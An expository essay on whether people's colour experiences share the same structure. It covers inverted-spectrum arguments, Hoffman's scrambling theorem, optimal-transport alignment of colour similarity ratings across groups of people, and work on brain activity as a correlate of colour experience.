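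Philosophers who want an example of undetectable inversion have therefore imagined perceivers with simpler or stranger colour vision. Sydney Shoemaker suggested someone who sees only black, white and greys, a scale that could be reversed. Ned Block argued that the mere possibility of creatures with a symmetrical colour space would make functionalism false, even if human colours cannot be inverted. David Hilbert and Mark Kalderon replied in 2000 that every possible quality space must be asymmetrical. If they are right, any rearrangement of the same qualities could be detected, but replacing them with different qualities that stand in the same relations could still go unnoticed.

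Palmer's more general conclusion, the *isomorphism constraint*, also covers replacement. Behaviour can reveal the relations among a person's experiences, but nothing that could vary while those relations stayed the same. To support this, he imagined a "colour machine" whose states are related to one another in the same way as human colour experiences. He thought the most promising experiments would alter one person's biology and let her compare her colour experiences before and after. Objective knowledge of someone else's experience still seemed impossible to him.

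Some commentaries published with Palmer's paper accepted the constraint but disputed its importance. *Out of sight but not out of mind* (1999) argues that functionalists need not worry about it, because they already accept such limits. It also argues that the nature of a colour experience depends partly on its relations to things outside colour space. If the warmth of red counts, for example, there are more relations to preserve and fewer ways to rearrange the colours. The constraint then applies to this larger structure.

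Lockhead and Huettel (1999), in *Isomorphisms and subjective colors*, compared ordinary pigments with the illusory colours that people see in flickering black-and-white patterns. The relations between colours were as similar for the illusory colours as for the pigments. They take this as evidence that people with similar physiology have isomorphic experiences. The result supports the view that people's experiences share a structure, but Palmer asked whether experiences with the same structure could still differ.

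### The scrambling theorem

In *The scrambling theorem* (2006), the cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman claims to have proved that colours can be exchanged in any way, however irregular colour space is. He concludes that conscious experiences cannot be identical with functional relations, though those relations might still cause them.

Let *X* be a set of colour experiences. The theorem represents a functional relation as a function *f* that takes one or more experiences and gives a value. In the case of similarity, *f* takes two colours and gives the distance between them. Let *b* be any one-to-one rearrangement of *X*. One can then define a second function,

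*f*′(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) = *f*(*b*⁻¹(*x*₁), …, *b*⁻¹(*x*ₙ)),

which undoes the rearrangement before applying *f*. It follows that *f*′(*b*(*x*₁), …, *b*(*x*ₙ)) = *f*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ). A person with the rearranged experiences and the function *f*′ will therefore give the same answers as a person with the original experiences and *f*.

Hoffman, in *Consciousness and the Interface Theory of Perception*, illustrates this with Jack and Jill, who both call tomatoes "red" and limes "green" although their experiences are swapped. Three colours show more clearly what the theorem assumes. Suppose that for Jack, red and orange are 1 apart, orange and blue 2, and red and blue 2.5. This space has no symmetries apart from the one that leaves everything in place. Jill's red and blue are exchanged:

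| | Tomato | Carrot | Sky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack's quality | red | orange | blue |
| Jill's quality | blue | orange | red |

The theorem gives Jill a function that puts blue and orange 1 apart and orange and red 2 apart. She and Jack then agree that a carrot looks more like a tomato than like the sky. But for Jill this means orange is more like blue than like red. If the similarity of two qualities depends on what the qualities are like, either Jill is wrong about her own experience or she could not exist. Palmer's argument from asymmetry assumes qualities keep their similarities when they change places. Hoffman's theorem drops this assumption, so it doesn't refute the argument.

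Structuralists reject the example for a different reason. If a quality is only its place among other qualities, whatever occupies the place of red in Jill's experience is red, and calling it "blue" merely changes its name. The theorem works only if each experience has an identity that doesn't depend on *f*, which structuralists deny.

According to Hoffman's *Reply to Byrne and Hilbert* (2006), the philosophers Alex Byrne and David Hilbert objected that the theorem confuses two kinds of possibility. They complained that it "makes no use of the special features of functional states" and tried to construct a counterexample. Hoffman replies that the counterexample represents functional relations by the values of *f* instead of by *f* itself, which is like confusing addition with the number 2.

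This may answer the counterexample, but the worry about possibility remains. One can consistently define a function that assigns silver's atomic number to gold, but that doesn't mean gold could have had that number, because having 79 protons is what makes something gold. A functionalist can likewise hold that red is identical with its role. They can then accept the theorem, which shows that another assignment of roles is mathematically consistent, and still deny that the experiences themselves could swap roles.

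Hoffman thinks that Jack and Jill could be functionally identical in every possible experiment, including recordings from their neurons, and that the theorem therefore also refutes integrated information theory's claim that experience is identical to a structure. The theory's defenders can give the same answer as the functionalist.

The construction is more plausible if *b* replaces Jack's qualities with entirely different ones rather than rearranging them. The new qualities could then really have the similarities that Jill reports. But Palmer's critics dispute whether such qualities are possible, and defining a function does not settle that question.

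### Could the same relations hold between different qualities?

Rosenthal argues that once we know which stimuli a quality enables a person to tell apart, there is nothing more to know about the quality. This also applies to symmetrical spaces, because he ties each place in the space to particular stimuli. The quality that enables someone to distinguish the red of a tomato from slightly different reds is red, even if the hue circle is perfectly symmetrical. The main objection is that telling two stimuli apart requires only that they produce different qualities, so a replacement set of qualities with the same differences would seem to enable the same distinctions. Rosenthal can answer that nobody has explained what a quality is apart from such differences. That puts the burden of proof on his critics but does not prove them wrong.

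Harrison (1999), in *Logical possibility and the isomorphism constraint*, argues that nobody can coherently specify two different sets of experiences with the same relations, and concludes that two such sets are not logically possible. The experience that replaced red in the second set would indeed be hard to describe, since we nearly always describe colours by comparing them with other colours. But red and green differ even though a person blind from birth cannot specify how.

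*The possibility of subisomorphic experiential differences* (1999) argues instead from neuroscience that the brain actively produces experiences by processes scientists can investigate, which rules out a passive inner observer who notices differences below the level of structure. This is a good argument against qualities that don't depend on the brain. It is weaker against the possibility that two brains could, through different processes, produce different qualities with the same relations between them.

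Realists about qualities hold that our ignorance of a difference does not remove it. Their best argument begins with a change that would be easy to notice. Wittgenstein imagined someone who complains that everything red looks blue today, and the other way round, and who remarks how cold the glowing coals look. Shoemaker and Block developed the case in four steps:

1. A person's colours could change places overnight.
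2. She could learn to call the coals "red" again while still remembering how they used to look.
3. She could then forget how they used to look, and so behave like everyone else.
4. If someone could end up in this condition, someone could be born in it.

The asymmetries of colour space complicate the third step, since she might still judge the wrong colours to be light. Daniel Dennett and others have also questioned whether her colours would stay inverted. Once she uses colour words normally, her memory that things used to look different may be mistaken, and once she has forgotten the change, the coals may look just as they did before. A realist can reply that this objection itself assumes there is a fact about whether her colours have changed back, and that she need not be able to discover it.

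Someone can accept Wittgenstein's case and still reject the last step. On what Shoemaker calls the Frege-Schlick view, it makes sense to compare one person's qualities at different times, but not different people's qualities. The logical positivists reached this conclusion because they thought unverifiable claims were meaningless. The view has the awkward consequence that although tomatoes plainly look red to most people, this cannot mean that most people have the same quality when they see one.

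Kleiner also writes that there is no reasonable way to call "my colour experience is equal to yours" true or false. This is a stronger claim than non-collatability, which means only that nobody has a method for finding out. Inferring it from non-collatability would require something like the positivists' theory of meaning, which most philosophers have given up for good reasons.

Even if the realist is right that people's qualities could differ, they may not actually differ. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, says it is widely accepted that the properties of experience depend lawfully on physical properties. If the same law holds for everyone, two people with identical brains in identical states have the same qualities. People with similar brains then probably have similar qualities, unless small physical differences can make a large difference to experience.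 Nobody knows enough about the law to rule that out. But for red and green to be swapped between two people without detection, either the law would have to be that sensitive or their brains would have to differ greatly without affecting behaviour.

Kleiner would object that researchers cannot discover the law by pooling reports from many people, because pooling assumes that the same word stands for the same quality in each person. Researchers could instead study one person at a time, as Palmer suggested, and then assume that the law they find is general, as scientists do with other laws. They would be inferring other people's qualities without comparing them directly, as people already do when they judge that others feel pain.

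The same reasoning suggests that the match is not exact. In 1968, Leo Hurvich and colleagues asked 50 people which wavelength looked green with no trace of blue or yellow, and the answers ranged from 490 to 520 nanometres. Even people with normal colour vision differ in the lenses and light-sensitive pigments of their eyes. If comparisons between people make sense at all, the same green light probably looks slightly bluish to one person and slightly yellowish to another.

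## What have experiments comparing people's colour similarities found?

Researchers can ask two people to judge how similar pairs of colours look and then compare their answers, although they cannot compare the two people's experiences directly. Human colour space is irregular, so swapping red and green should change some of the similarity relations within it. Researchers have recently used this irregularity to match different people's colour structures without first assuming that a red patch looks the same to everyone.

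### Why a correlation assumes the match

The usual way to compare two tables of dissimilarities is to correlate them entry by entry, which neuroscientists call representational similarity analysis. Suppose that four people rate how different a tomato, a carrot and the sky look in colour:

| | Tomato and carrot | Carrot and sky | Tomato and sky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Ben | 2 | 1 | 2.5 |
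| Cara | 1 | 2 | 2.1 |
| Dan | 1 | 2.1 | 2 |

Ann's and Ben's ratings have a correlation of only 0.14, but they contain the same three distances, and one way of matching the objects preserves all three. Ann's tomato goes with Ben's sky, her sky with his tomato, and her carrot with his carrot. Their experiences could therefore have the same structure, with the tomato and sky in swapped places. The correlation doesn't detect this because it compares their ratings of the same pair of objects, such as the tomato and carrot. That makes sense only if each object has the same place in both people's experience, and whether it does is what the researcher wanted to find out.

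Cara's and Dan's ratings have a correlation of 0.99, mainly because both of them find the sky very different from the tomato and the carrot. But their distances match exactly only if her tomato is paired with his carrot and her carrot with his tomato. That pairing depends on a difference of 0.1, which barely affects the correlation.

### Matching without labels

In *Is my "red" your "red"?*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025) propose matching colours using only their relations to one another, and checking afterwards which stimuli they were. They call this unsupervised alignment. Their method, Gromov–Wasserstein optimal transport, belongs to a branch of mathematics that studies the most efficient way to move material, such as sand, from one set of places to another.

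Let *D*ᵢⱼ be the dissimilarity of colours *i* and *j* in one table, and *D*′ₖₗ the dissimilarity of colours *k* and *l* in the other. Each colour in the first table has a pile of sand to distribute among the colours in the second, and Γᵢₖ is the amount that goes from *i* to *k*. With *n* colours, every colour sends out 1/*n* of the sand and receives 1/*n*. A computer looks for the Γ that minimises

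Σ (*D*ᵢⱼ − *D*′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ,

where the sum runs over all *i*, *j*, *k* and *l*. Matching *i* with *k* and *j* with *l* costs nothing if *i* and *j* are as far apart as *k* and *l*, and costs more the further the two distances differ. The formula never compares a colour in one table directly with a colour in the other.

With three colours, one can find the best matching by hand. Suppose that for one person red and orange are 1 apart, orange and blue 2, and red and blue 2.5. Another person's three colours have no names, only the letters P, Q and R. P and Q are 2.5 apart, Q and R are 1 apart, and P and R are 2 apart. There are six ways to pair the colours off:

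| Red goes to | Orange goes to | Blue goes to | Sum of squared differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Q | R | 2.25 + 1 + 0.25 = 3.5 |
| P | R | Q | 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 |
| Q | P | R | 2.25 + 0 + 2.25 = 4.5 |
| Q | R | P | 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 |
| R | P | Q | 1 + 0.25 + 2.25 = 3.5 |
| R | Q | P | 0 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 |

The full formula counts each pair of colours twice and multiplies by 1/9, but this doesn't change the ranking. The best matching sends red to Q, orange to R and blue to P. The corresponding Γ has 1/3 in those three cells and zero everywhere else. The researcher waits until this point to look up which stimuli P, Q and R were. The alignment is correct if Q was the red patch, R the orange one and P the blue one.

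The second-best alignment swaps red and orange and has a sum of 0.5. A little noise in the ratings could make it the best, so alignments tend to confuse colours whose distances to all the others are similar. Γ can also match one colour partly to each of several candidates, which lets the researcher read its entries as probabilities.

For 93 colours there are about 10¹⁴⁴ one-to-one matchings, far too many to try. As in multidimensional scaling, the computer has to improve a starting guess step by step, and it may stop at a poor solution. Kawakita and colleagues therefore ran the search 200 times for each comparison, from random starting points, and kept the solution with the smallest mismatch between the two sets of similarities. Choosing the solution that matched the most colours correctly would have required the colour labels, which the method is meant to do without.

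### Ninety-three colours

Kawakita and colleagues recruited their participants online. On each trial, two coloured circles appeared on a grey background for a quarter of a second, and colour-typical participants then rated the pair from 0 (most similar) to 7 (most different). Everyone rated the same sequence of pairs twice. The researchers excluded anyone whose two sets of ratings correlated below 0.5 or who failed simple attention checks, leaving 426 of the 488 colour-typical participants.

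Another 548 people described themselves as colour-blind and took an online version of the Ishihara test, in which people read numbers made of coloured dots. The researchers excluded those who could read numbers that red-green colour blindness normally hides, and those who had trouble with numbers they should have been able to read. This left 257 people, most of whom probably had some form of red-green colour blindness.

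The 93 colours make 4,371 pairs, counting each colour paired with itself. Colour-typical participants rated 162 of these pairs and colour-blind participants 81, far too few to estimate any one person's structure. So the researchers pooled 75 ratings from each of 128 people, 9,600 in total, to estimate one structure for a group. They placed the colours in a space of up to 20 dimensions so that the distances fitted the pooled ratings, and used those distances for the alignment. Straight-line distances always obey the rules for a metric, so this step removed any asymmetries or violations of the triangle inequality in the ratings.

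The researchers made twenty random pairs of groups for each comparison. The table gives the average percentage of colours for which the same physical colour was the most probable match, or among the three or five most probable.

| Groups compared | First | Top three | Top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two colour-typical groups | 51% | 83% | 94% |
| Two colour-blind groups | 57% | 87% | 95% |
| One colour-typical, one colour-blind | 3.8% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
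| Chance | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.4% |

The matching rate was 51% even though each colour had 93 possible partners, many of which looked much like the right one. Within each kind of colour vision, all twenty comparisons did well above chance. A perfectly even hue circle could not have given this result, because all its rotations would have fitted equally well. The average structure of human colour similarity therefore has enough irregularities to identify most colours at least roughly.

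### What pooling leaves open

The experiment did not match any individual with any other, and the team accepted in a University of Tokyo press release that "we could not say anything about individual differences". But the paper's abstract goes further than group averages allow, stating that the results imply colour-typical people's red is "relationally equivalent" to the red of other colour-typical people.

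If one colour-typical person in ten had an unusual colour structure, each random group of 128 would contain about 13 such people, and the two groups' averages would still be nearly the same. Large random samples from one population tend to have similar averages however much its members vary. The result therefore does not show how closely each person follows the average. It does show that many people's similarities have something in common, because if everyone's were arranged differently, the averages would have been almost flat and the computer could not have aligned them.

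The researchers also tried groups of 16, 32 and 64 people, but only groups of 128 gave results clearly above chance every time. From this they estimate that aligning individuals would take more than 4,000 ratings per person. At the experiment's pace, that would take roughly eight hours.

People with ordinary colour vision appear to differ reliably in how they judge colour similarity. In one experiment, participants compared 58 colours three at a time, and the researchers built a three-dimensional map for each participant. A participant's own map predicted the choices not used to build it better than other people's maps or a standard colour space did. The maps fell into two clusters, and the colour categories were more distinct in one cluster than in the other. If people with ordinary colour vision fall into these two groups, an average across both may not describe anyone exactly.

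### Colour-blind and colour-typical people

Two colour similarity structures can be correlated even when few of their colours match. In *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (2024), the same team reported a correlation of 0.57 between the colour-blind and colour-typical structures, but only 7 of the 93 colours (7.53%) matched correctly. One pair of groups in the 2025 paper had a higher correlation, 0.66, but only one colour matched.

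The 2025 paper attributes the failure to local differences. Reds and greens lie close together in the colour-blind structure and far apart in the colour-typical one, although the structures look alike overall. Like Cara's and Dan's ratings, they share most of the large differences but differ in details that the matching depends on. Kawakita and colleagues also simulated pairs of structures, each with a correlation of about 0.7 between them, and found that some pairs aligned almost perfectly and others no better than chance.

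Noise in the colour-blind participants' ratings is an unlikely explanation, because two colour-blind groups matched each other slightly better than two colour-typical groups did. The best matching between a colour-blind group and a colour-typical group also fit consistently worse than the best matching between two groups of the same kind, so the computer was not just choosing wrongly among several equally good solutions.

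The difference in procedure between the groups is harder to dismiss. Colour-blind participants rated colours on a scale from −4 to 4 with no zero, while the others used 0 to 7, and the circles appeared in different positions on the screen. These changes could have stretched some distances between colours more than others. Comparing two colour-blind groups would not reveal this, because both used the same version. Still, the most obvious difference was that reds and greens were closer together for colour-blind participants, as red-green colour blindness should produce.

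A failed alignment also does not show how different two structures are. If a few displaced colours can disrupt the whole matching, two people's structures might fail to align even though they agree about nearly every pair of colours. Judging how much of their colour experience is alike requires the correlation, the alignment cost and the list of mismatched colours as well as the matching rate.

### Children and adults

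Kawakita and colleagues acknowledge that colour similarity judgements can reflect concepts and other knowledge as well as how the colours look. Testing children offers a partial check on this, because they are still learning to use colour words.

In *Comparing color qualia structures through a similarity task in young children versus adults* (2025), Moriguchi, Watanabe and colleagues asked children aged 3 to 12 in Japan, children aged 6 to 8 in China and adults in Japan to rate the similarity of pairs of colours on a four-point scale. They designed the task to be easy and engaging for young children, and about half of the 3-year-olds they assessed completed a touch-panel version and gave reliable answers. The colour structures were quite similar across ages and countries, although the ratings of some pairs changed with age. The researchers took this similarity as evidence that the structure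 of colour experience emerges early. In Kyoto University's *Do you see what I see?* (2025), Moriguchi says the study provides a new way to investigate young children's conscious experience.

Bosten and Franklin (2025), in *Do color similarity judgments vary with age*, reject the claim of novelty because researchers had already applied multidimensional scaling to children's colour judgements. They also argue that noise explains the changes with age. They simulated each child by taking a random adult's ratings and replacing some with random answers, from 20% for a 3-year-old down to 5% for a 12-year-old. They added variation to every rating, with more for younger children. The simulated children showed the same changes with age as the real ones.

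The reason is that when the true answer is at the end of a four-point scale, random answers can move the average in only one direction. Suppose adults always rate a certain pair 1. A child who agrees with them but answers at random 20% of the time will average 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 1.3. A child who answers at random 5% of the time will average about 1.08. The pair's similarity seems to change with age even though the pair looks the same to everyone.

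This criticism slightly strengthens the main finding, because if noise accounts for the differences between children and adults, the data give no evidence that colours look more or less alike to children than to adults. But the simulation shows only that noise is enough to produce the pattern, so there could still be small real differences. The finding also excludes the 3-year-olds who could not do the task, and children old enough to do it may already have learned a lot about colours from adults.

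Bosten and Franklin have another objection, which also applies to the experiments on adults. Models of basic colour signals in the visual system can already account well for maps made from similarity ratings. A change in the cones, the pathways from the eye or the cortex could alter the ratings, so in their view the task cannot isolate anything specific to qualia. Qualia researchers can reply that experience may get its structure from those early signals, in which case the ratings would reflect both. That is a reasonable answer to the claim that ratings reveal nothing about experience, but it does not show whether a particular difference in ratings comes from experience, from an earlier stage or from the way people use the scale.

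### From groups to individuals

Hendren and colleagues cite a 2026 preprint by Togashi and colleagues, *Robust individual alignment of color qualia structures*, which aligns individuals rather than groups and works towards classifying divergent colour experiences by their structure. Individual alignment avoids averaging, which can hide an unusual person's results in a group of 128. It could also separate people who share a diagnosis of colour blindness but confuse different colours.

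A match between parts of two people's structures would not be enough to show that the structures are equivalent. In *Principal bundle geometry of qualia* (2026), Oizumi, Lim and Kanai divide a structure into what its symmetries change and what they leave unchanged. If colours formed a perfect cylinder, for example, with hue running around it and lightness along it, a rotation would change every hue but no lightness. Two people could then agree completely about lightness while one person's hues were rotated relative to the other's. The researchers propose a two-stage protocol that compares both whole structures and parts of them, and they count people's structures as equivalent only if the whole structures align very well.

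Another approach is to compare people without matching their colours at all. Kusano, Saigo and Tsuchiya (2026) propose indices for this in *Measuring the diversity of qualia*, which applies category theory to data from perception experiments. One long-established index from category theory, called magnitude, gives an idea of how such a measure can work. It estimates how many distinct things a set effectively contains. For two points at a distance *d*, it is

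2 / (1 + *e*⁻ᵈ).

The magnitude of a pair of points is 1 when they coincide and approaches 2 as they move apart. If red and green are 3 apart for one person, they count as about 1.9 colours, and if they are 0.5 apart for another, they count as about 1.2. A diversity index like this could show that a colour-blind person experiences less variety among reds and greens, without assuming which of his colours corresponds to which of another person's. But very different structures can have the same magnitude. Magnitude also depends on the unit of distance, so a person who gave higher dissimilarity ratings would seem to have more varied experiences. Diversity indices are therefore better used alongside an alignment than in place of one.

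### Does a match mean a shared experience?

*New Scientist* described the alignment results as "the strongest evidence yet" that people share the same subjective experiences of colour. The philosopher Keith Allen disagrees in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*. As he understands it, the research rests on the hypothesis that people whose colour experiences have the same overall structure have identical experiences. He objects that colours are so closely related that one difference affects all the others. If red looks different to two people, every other colour does too, and the overall structure of their experiences may still be the same.

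Kawakita and colleagues call a match one of the necessary conditions for two people to have the same experiences, and warn that it may not be sufficient without others. Both they and Allen mention that language models can produce colour similarities that align with people's, and neither concludes that the models experience colour. So Allen's objection counts more against the reporting, and against anyone who infers equivalent qualities from equivalent relations, than against the method.

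His argument also helps show which differences an alignment could detect. If only red looked different to someone, its similarities to orange, pink and other colours would change, and an alignment could reveal this with enough ratings. It could also reveal an inverted spectrum in which the exchanged colours kept their old similarities. It could not reveal a change that replaced every colour with a different one but left the relations between them the same.

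Kawakita and colleagues also conjecture that two people must have different experiences if their structures do not match exactly. Noisy ratings never match exactly, so using this rule requires an estimate of how much mismatch would arise from noise alone. For groups, the comparisons between people with the same kind of colour vision provide this estimate, and the mismatch between colour-blind and colour-typical people is far larger. But it shows only that their colour experiences differ somewhere. Whether a colour-blind person's blue must differ too, and not just the reds and greens, depends on whether Clark or Rosenthal is right about what defines a colour.

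## Does brain activity share the structure of experience?

Experiments on colour similarity compare different people's judgements with each other. Neuroscientists also compare judgements with brain activity to find out whether the two have the same structure. They can't compare a quality directly with a pattern of firing neurons, but they can check whether the activity that red produces is more like the activity for orange than the activity for blue.

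Representational similarity analysis can test whether brain activity shares the structure of experience. Researchers show a person a series of stimuli and record the brain activity that each one produces, either from single neurons or at many points in a brain scan. They calculate how much the activity patterns for each pair of stimuli differ and put the results in a table. They then correlate this table with a second one, which contains people's judgements of how different the stimuli look.

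Suppose that people judge red and orange to be 1 apart, orange and blue 2, and red and blue 2.5. In two brain areas, the colours produce these levels of activity in two groups of neurons:

| | Red | Orange | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area A | (4, 0) | (3, 1) | (0, 3) |
| Area B | (4, 0) | (0, 3) | (3, 1) |

In area A, the straight-line distances between the patterns are 1.41 for red and orange, 3.61 for orange and blue, and 5 for red and blue. Their correlation with the judgements is 0.998. In area B, the distances for the same pairs are 5, 3.61 and 1.41, and the correlation is −0.95. Both areas have a distinct pattern for each colour, so a computer could learn to tell from either one which colour the person was seeing. Decoding colours from an area therefore does not show that the area shares the structure of colour experience.

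Researchers also have to choose how to measure the difference between two patterns. A common choice is 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the patterns. On this measure, the difference between a pattern and the same pattern at twice the strength is zero. Some evidence supports ignoring strength in this way. Fleming and Shea (2024), in *Quality space computations for consciousness*, describe recordings made inside patients' brains while the patients looked at pictures. Activity in the visual areas soon weakened, but the differences between the patterns for different kinds of picture remained stable, and what the patients saw presumably did too.

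### The structural constraint

A neural correlate of consciousness is the brain activity that goes with a conscious experience. Activity that merely varies with an experience is fairly easy to find, because areas that send signals to the true correlate, or receive signals from it, often vary too. To narrow the candidates, Fink, Kob and Lyre (2021), in *A structural constraint on neural correlates of consciousness*, propose that activity counts as the proper correlate of a range of experiences only if it preserves the structure of those experiences.

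One example is a 2009 brain-imaging study by Brouwer and Heeger, which decoded colours from both V1, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes, and V4, a later visual area. The patterns in V4 came closest to reproducing the circle of hues. The structural constraint would therefore make V4, but not V1, a candidate for the correlate of colour experience. However, Paßler and Doerig point out that several areas matched the colour circle to some degree, so the contrast between V4 and V1 is less sharp.

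Lyre goes further with a theory he calls neurophenomenal structuralism. It combines the structuralist claim that a quality is nothing more than its place among other qualities with the claim that the brain mirrors this structure. The map from brain to experience can be many-to-one, because brains change constantly and different neural arrangements can have the same structure, but it must preserve relations such as similarity. Yoshimi's function from brain states to conscious states can also be many-to-one, but its definition doesn't require similar brain states to go with similar experiences.

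One of Lyre's arguments is that if qualities were intrinsic and unrelated, it would be hard to explain why some colours are more alike than others. But intrinsic properties can be related. Two people's heights can be more or less alike, although neither height depends on the other. The structural constraint does not need this argument, because someone who thinks there is more to red than its relations can still use those relations to look for its neural basis.

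The theory is meant to explain only what an experience is like. Lyre leaves it to other theories to explain when a brain state is conscious at all. So if activity in V4 kept its colour structure in someone under anaesthesia, this would not show that she was seeing colours.

### Kleiner's doubts

Kleiner argues that nobody has justified the assumption that the map between brain and experience preserves structure. Such a map relates two structures that are already specified. If only one side has a structure, any one-to-one pairing can be made to preserve it by copying its relations to the other side, which is how the Newman problem arises. So the map cannot explain where the structure of experience comes from.

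Kleiner also objects that the map only pairs individual points, such as red with one pattern of brain activity and orange with another. It does not specify how the structure of experience would differ if the brain were different, which explanations and predictions need to know. He compares the brain to a computer game, where the code completely determines the scene on the screen but nothing in the code has the shape of the scene. Experience could depend on the brain in the same way. Integrated information theory already works somewhat like this, since it calculates the structure of an experience from a description of a physical system instead of looking for a copy of that structure in the system. Kleiner concludes that if the map had to preserve structure, integrated information theory would be false before anyone had tested it.

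The point about copying relations is a weak objection to the experiments, because researchers measure the differences between activity patterns separately from the judged differences between colours, and the two can disagree, as they do in area B. The computer game is a better objection, because it challenges the claim that the correlate *must* mirror experience. A defender could answer that people can report which colours look alike, so the brain must at some stage produce signals that reflect those similarities. But that stage could come after the activity on which the experience depends, just as two scenes in a game may look alike only once the code has run. A good match in V4 is therefore some evidence that V4 is the correlate, but we can rule out V1 for its poor match only if we already accept that the correlate must mirror experience.

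### Comparing one brain with another

If the structure of experience is similar in different people and brain activity mirrors that structure, their brain activity should have a similar structure too. Most researchers test this by correlating tables from different brains. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* applies this method to scans of eight people who viewed thousands of photographs. The method assumes that each photograph has the same place in everyone's structure.

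Takeda, Abe and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised alignment reveals structural commonalities and differences in neural representations*, dropped this assumption. They used the same kind of unsupervised alignment as the colour experiments, which matches items by their relations alone. For mice, they used electrode recordings of neurons responding to 118 natural scenes. They divided the mice into two groups of 16, combined the recordings within each group, and aligned the two sets of recordings. For humans, they used brain scans of people viewing 515 scenes, with four people in each group. They repeated each comparison ten times, dividing the subjects into groups differently each time.

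| Brain area | Scenes matched correctly | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse primary visual cortex | 93.6% | 0.85% |
| Five other mouse visual areas | 47.4% to 100% | 0.85% |
| Mouse visual thalamus | 2.8% | 0.85% |
| Mouse hippocampus | 0.8% | 0.85% |
| Human V1 | 21% | 0.2% |
| Four human areas that respond to objects or places | 4.8% to 11% | 0.2% |
| Human retrosplenial cortex, which also responds to places | 0.5% | 0.2% |
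| Human medial temporal lobe | 0.5% | 0.2% |

The human results are weaker, probably because scans are noisier than electrode recordings and the groups were smaller. Many of the mistakes matched similar items, such as a dining table with a chair.

As with colour-blind and colour-typical people, a moderate correlation did not guarantee alignment. The two groups' tables for the thalamus had a correlation of about 0.4, but almost no scenes matched. Between the primary visual cortex and one of the later visual areas in mice, the correlation was 0.53 and only 2.2% of scenes matched. Between two of the later areas, it was 0.77 and 89.4% matched. Takeda and colleagues cannot explain why the tables for the primary visual cortex align but those for the thalamus, which provides much of its input, do not.

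These results show that the visual cortex organises scenes similarly in different groups of animals or people. They are weaker evidence about experience, because the researchers compared brains only with other brains, not with judgements of how the scenes looked. Two cameras pointed at the same 118 scenes would also produce tables that align. The method also relies partly on labels. To combine 16 mice into one group, the researchers had to match the animals' responses to each scene, which assumes within the group the correspondence that the alignment then tests between groups. When Takeda and colleagues tried to align individuals, the results were statistically unreliable.

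Michael Bannert and Andreas Bartels scanned the brains of 15 adults who were watching red, green or yellow rings at two levels of brightness, according to Technology Networks' *Do We All See Red the Same Way?* Before showing any colours, they used black-and-white patterns to map which part of the visual field each point in the brain responded to. This let them match points in one brain with points in another. They then trained a computer on the colour responses of all but one participant, and it could identify the colours the remaining participant was seeing. Bartels says in University of Tübingen's *Signals from the brain reveal what color a person is seeing* (2025) that the predictions were reliable.

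This experiment could detect a difference that a comparison of relations might miss. If one participant's brain responded to red as everyone else's did to green, and vice versa, the computer would misidentify the colours that person saw, even if all the relations between the colours were the same.

But the shared patterns may have little to do with how colours look. They consist partly of stronger responses to certain colours in certain parts of the visual field. In one brain area, points representing the centre of the visual field responded more to yellow, and points representing the edge responded more to red. Cones are also unevenly distributed across the retina, so some of these differences could begin in the eye. Two people could share these response patterns and still experience different colour qualities. Bannert says in the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics' *The colors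 we perceive follow consistent brain codes in all humans* (2025) that the results cannot settle whether people's experiences of a colour are identical.

| Method | What it assumes | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Representational similarity analysis | Each stimulus corresponds to itself | Whether two tables of differences agree |
| Takeda and colleagues' alignment | Scenes correspond within each group | Whether relations alone match the scenes between groups |
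| Bannert and Bartels's prediction | Points in two brains correspond if they respond alike to black-and-white patterns | Whether a colour produces similar activity at corresponding points |

### The problem of computational context

All three methods treat the differences between activity patterns as a fact about a brain area. Paßler and Doerig object that these differences matter only if the rest of the brain makes use of them. Suppose that an area has three groups of neurons, which respond most to red, orange and blue respectively. Red produces the activity (1, 0.8, 0.1), orange (0.8, 1, 0.2) and blue (0.1, 0.2, 1). How similar the colours are for a later area depends on what that area responds to:

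| What the later area responds to | Red and orange | Orange and blue | Red and blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole pattern | 0.30 | 1.33 | 1.41 |
| Only which group is most active | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Only the total activity | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

A researcher who records all three groups will find the distances in the top row, with orange between red and blue. If the later area responds only to the most active group, every colour is equally different from every other. If it responds only to the total, blue is closer to red than to orange. The activity in the original area is the same in each case. Paßler and Doerig note that in 2019 Zaidi and Conway proposed a winner-takes-all process for colour, like the one in the middle row, so V4 might match the colour circle without the brain using the match.

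They conclude that a neural structure is a plausible correlate only if changing it would change behaviour in a systematic way. This excludes the physical layout of neurons, because moving a neuron while keeping all its connections would make no difference to the signals it sends. They also exclude the causal structures of integrated information theory, because disabling an inactive neuron changes the causal structure but not what the person does at that moment. But a neuron that is inactive when someone sees red may be active when she sees blue, so disabling it could change how similar she judges the two colours to be. The argument therefore works only for neurons that stay inactive throughout the series of judgements.

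What a structure represents also depends on its context. Hue and saturation can be described with two axes, red–green and blue–yellow. Psychologists often describe emotions with two axes too, from unpleasant to pleasant and from calm to aroused. If two brain areas had activity spaces of exactly the same two-dimensional shape, nothing within either area would determine which was for colours and which for emotions. Paßler and Doerig think the difference comes from the areas' connections to the rest of the brain, and that with the right rewiring the two could exchange roles.

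Experiments on ferrets provide some support. Researchers redirected nerve fibres from the animals' eyes into the auditory pathway, and the auditory cortex developed some of the organisation of visual cortex and supported visual behaviour. However, the rewiring changed both the area's inputs and its internal organisation, so the experiments cannot show which matters for experience.

Someone who thinks experience depends only on local activity could reply that people might experience a structure even if the rest of the brain didn't use it. Paßler and Doerig can't rule this out. But people's judgements would then be no evidence about that structure, and researchers construct quality spaces from such judgements.

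### Silencing part of the space

Fleming and Shea ask whether a quality depends on parts of the space that the person is not using. On what they call the *instantiated relations* view, people experience relations only between qualities they are currently experiencing, such as the red and green of a tomato plant. On the *whole-structure* view, the entire space contributes to each experience. They compare this to the blue dot on a phone's map, which shows where someone is in relation to everywhere else on it.

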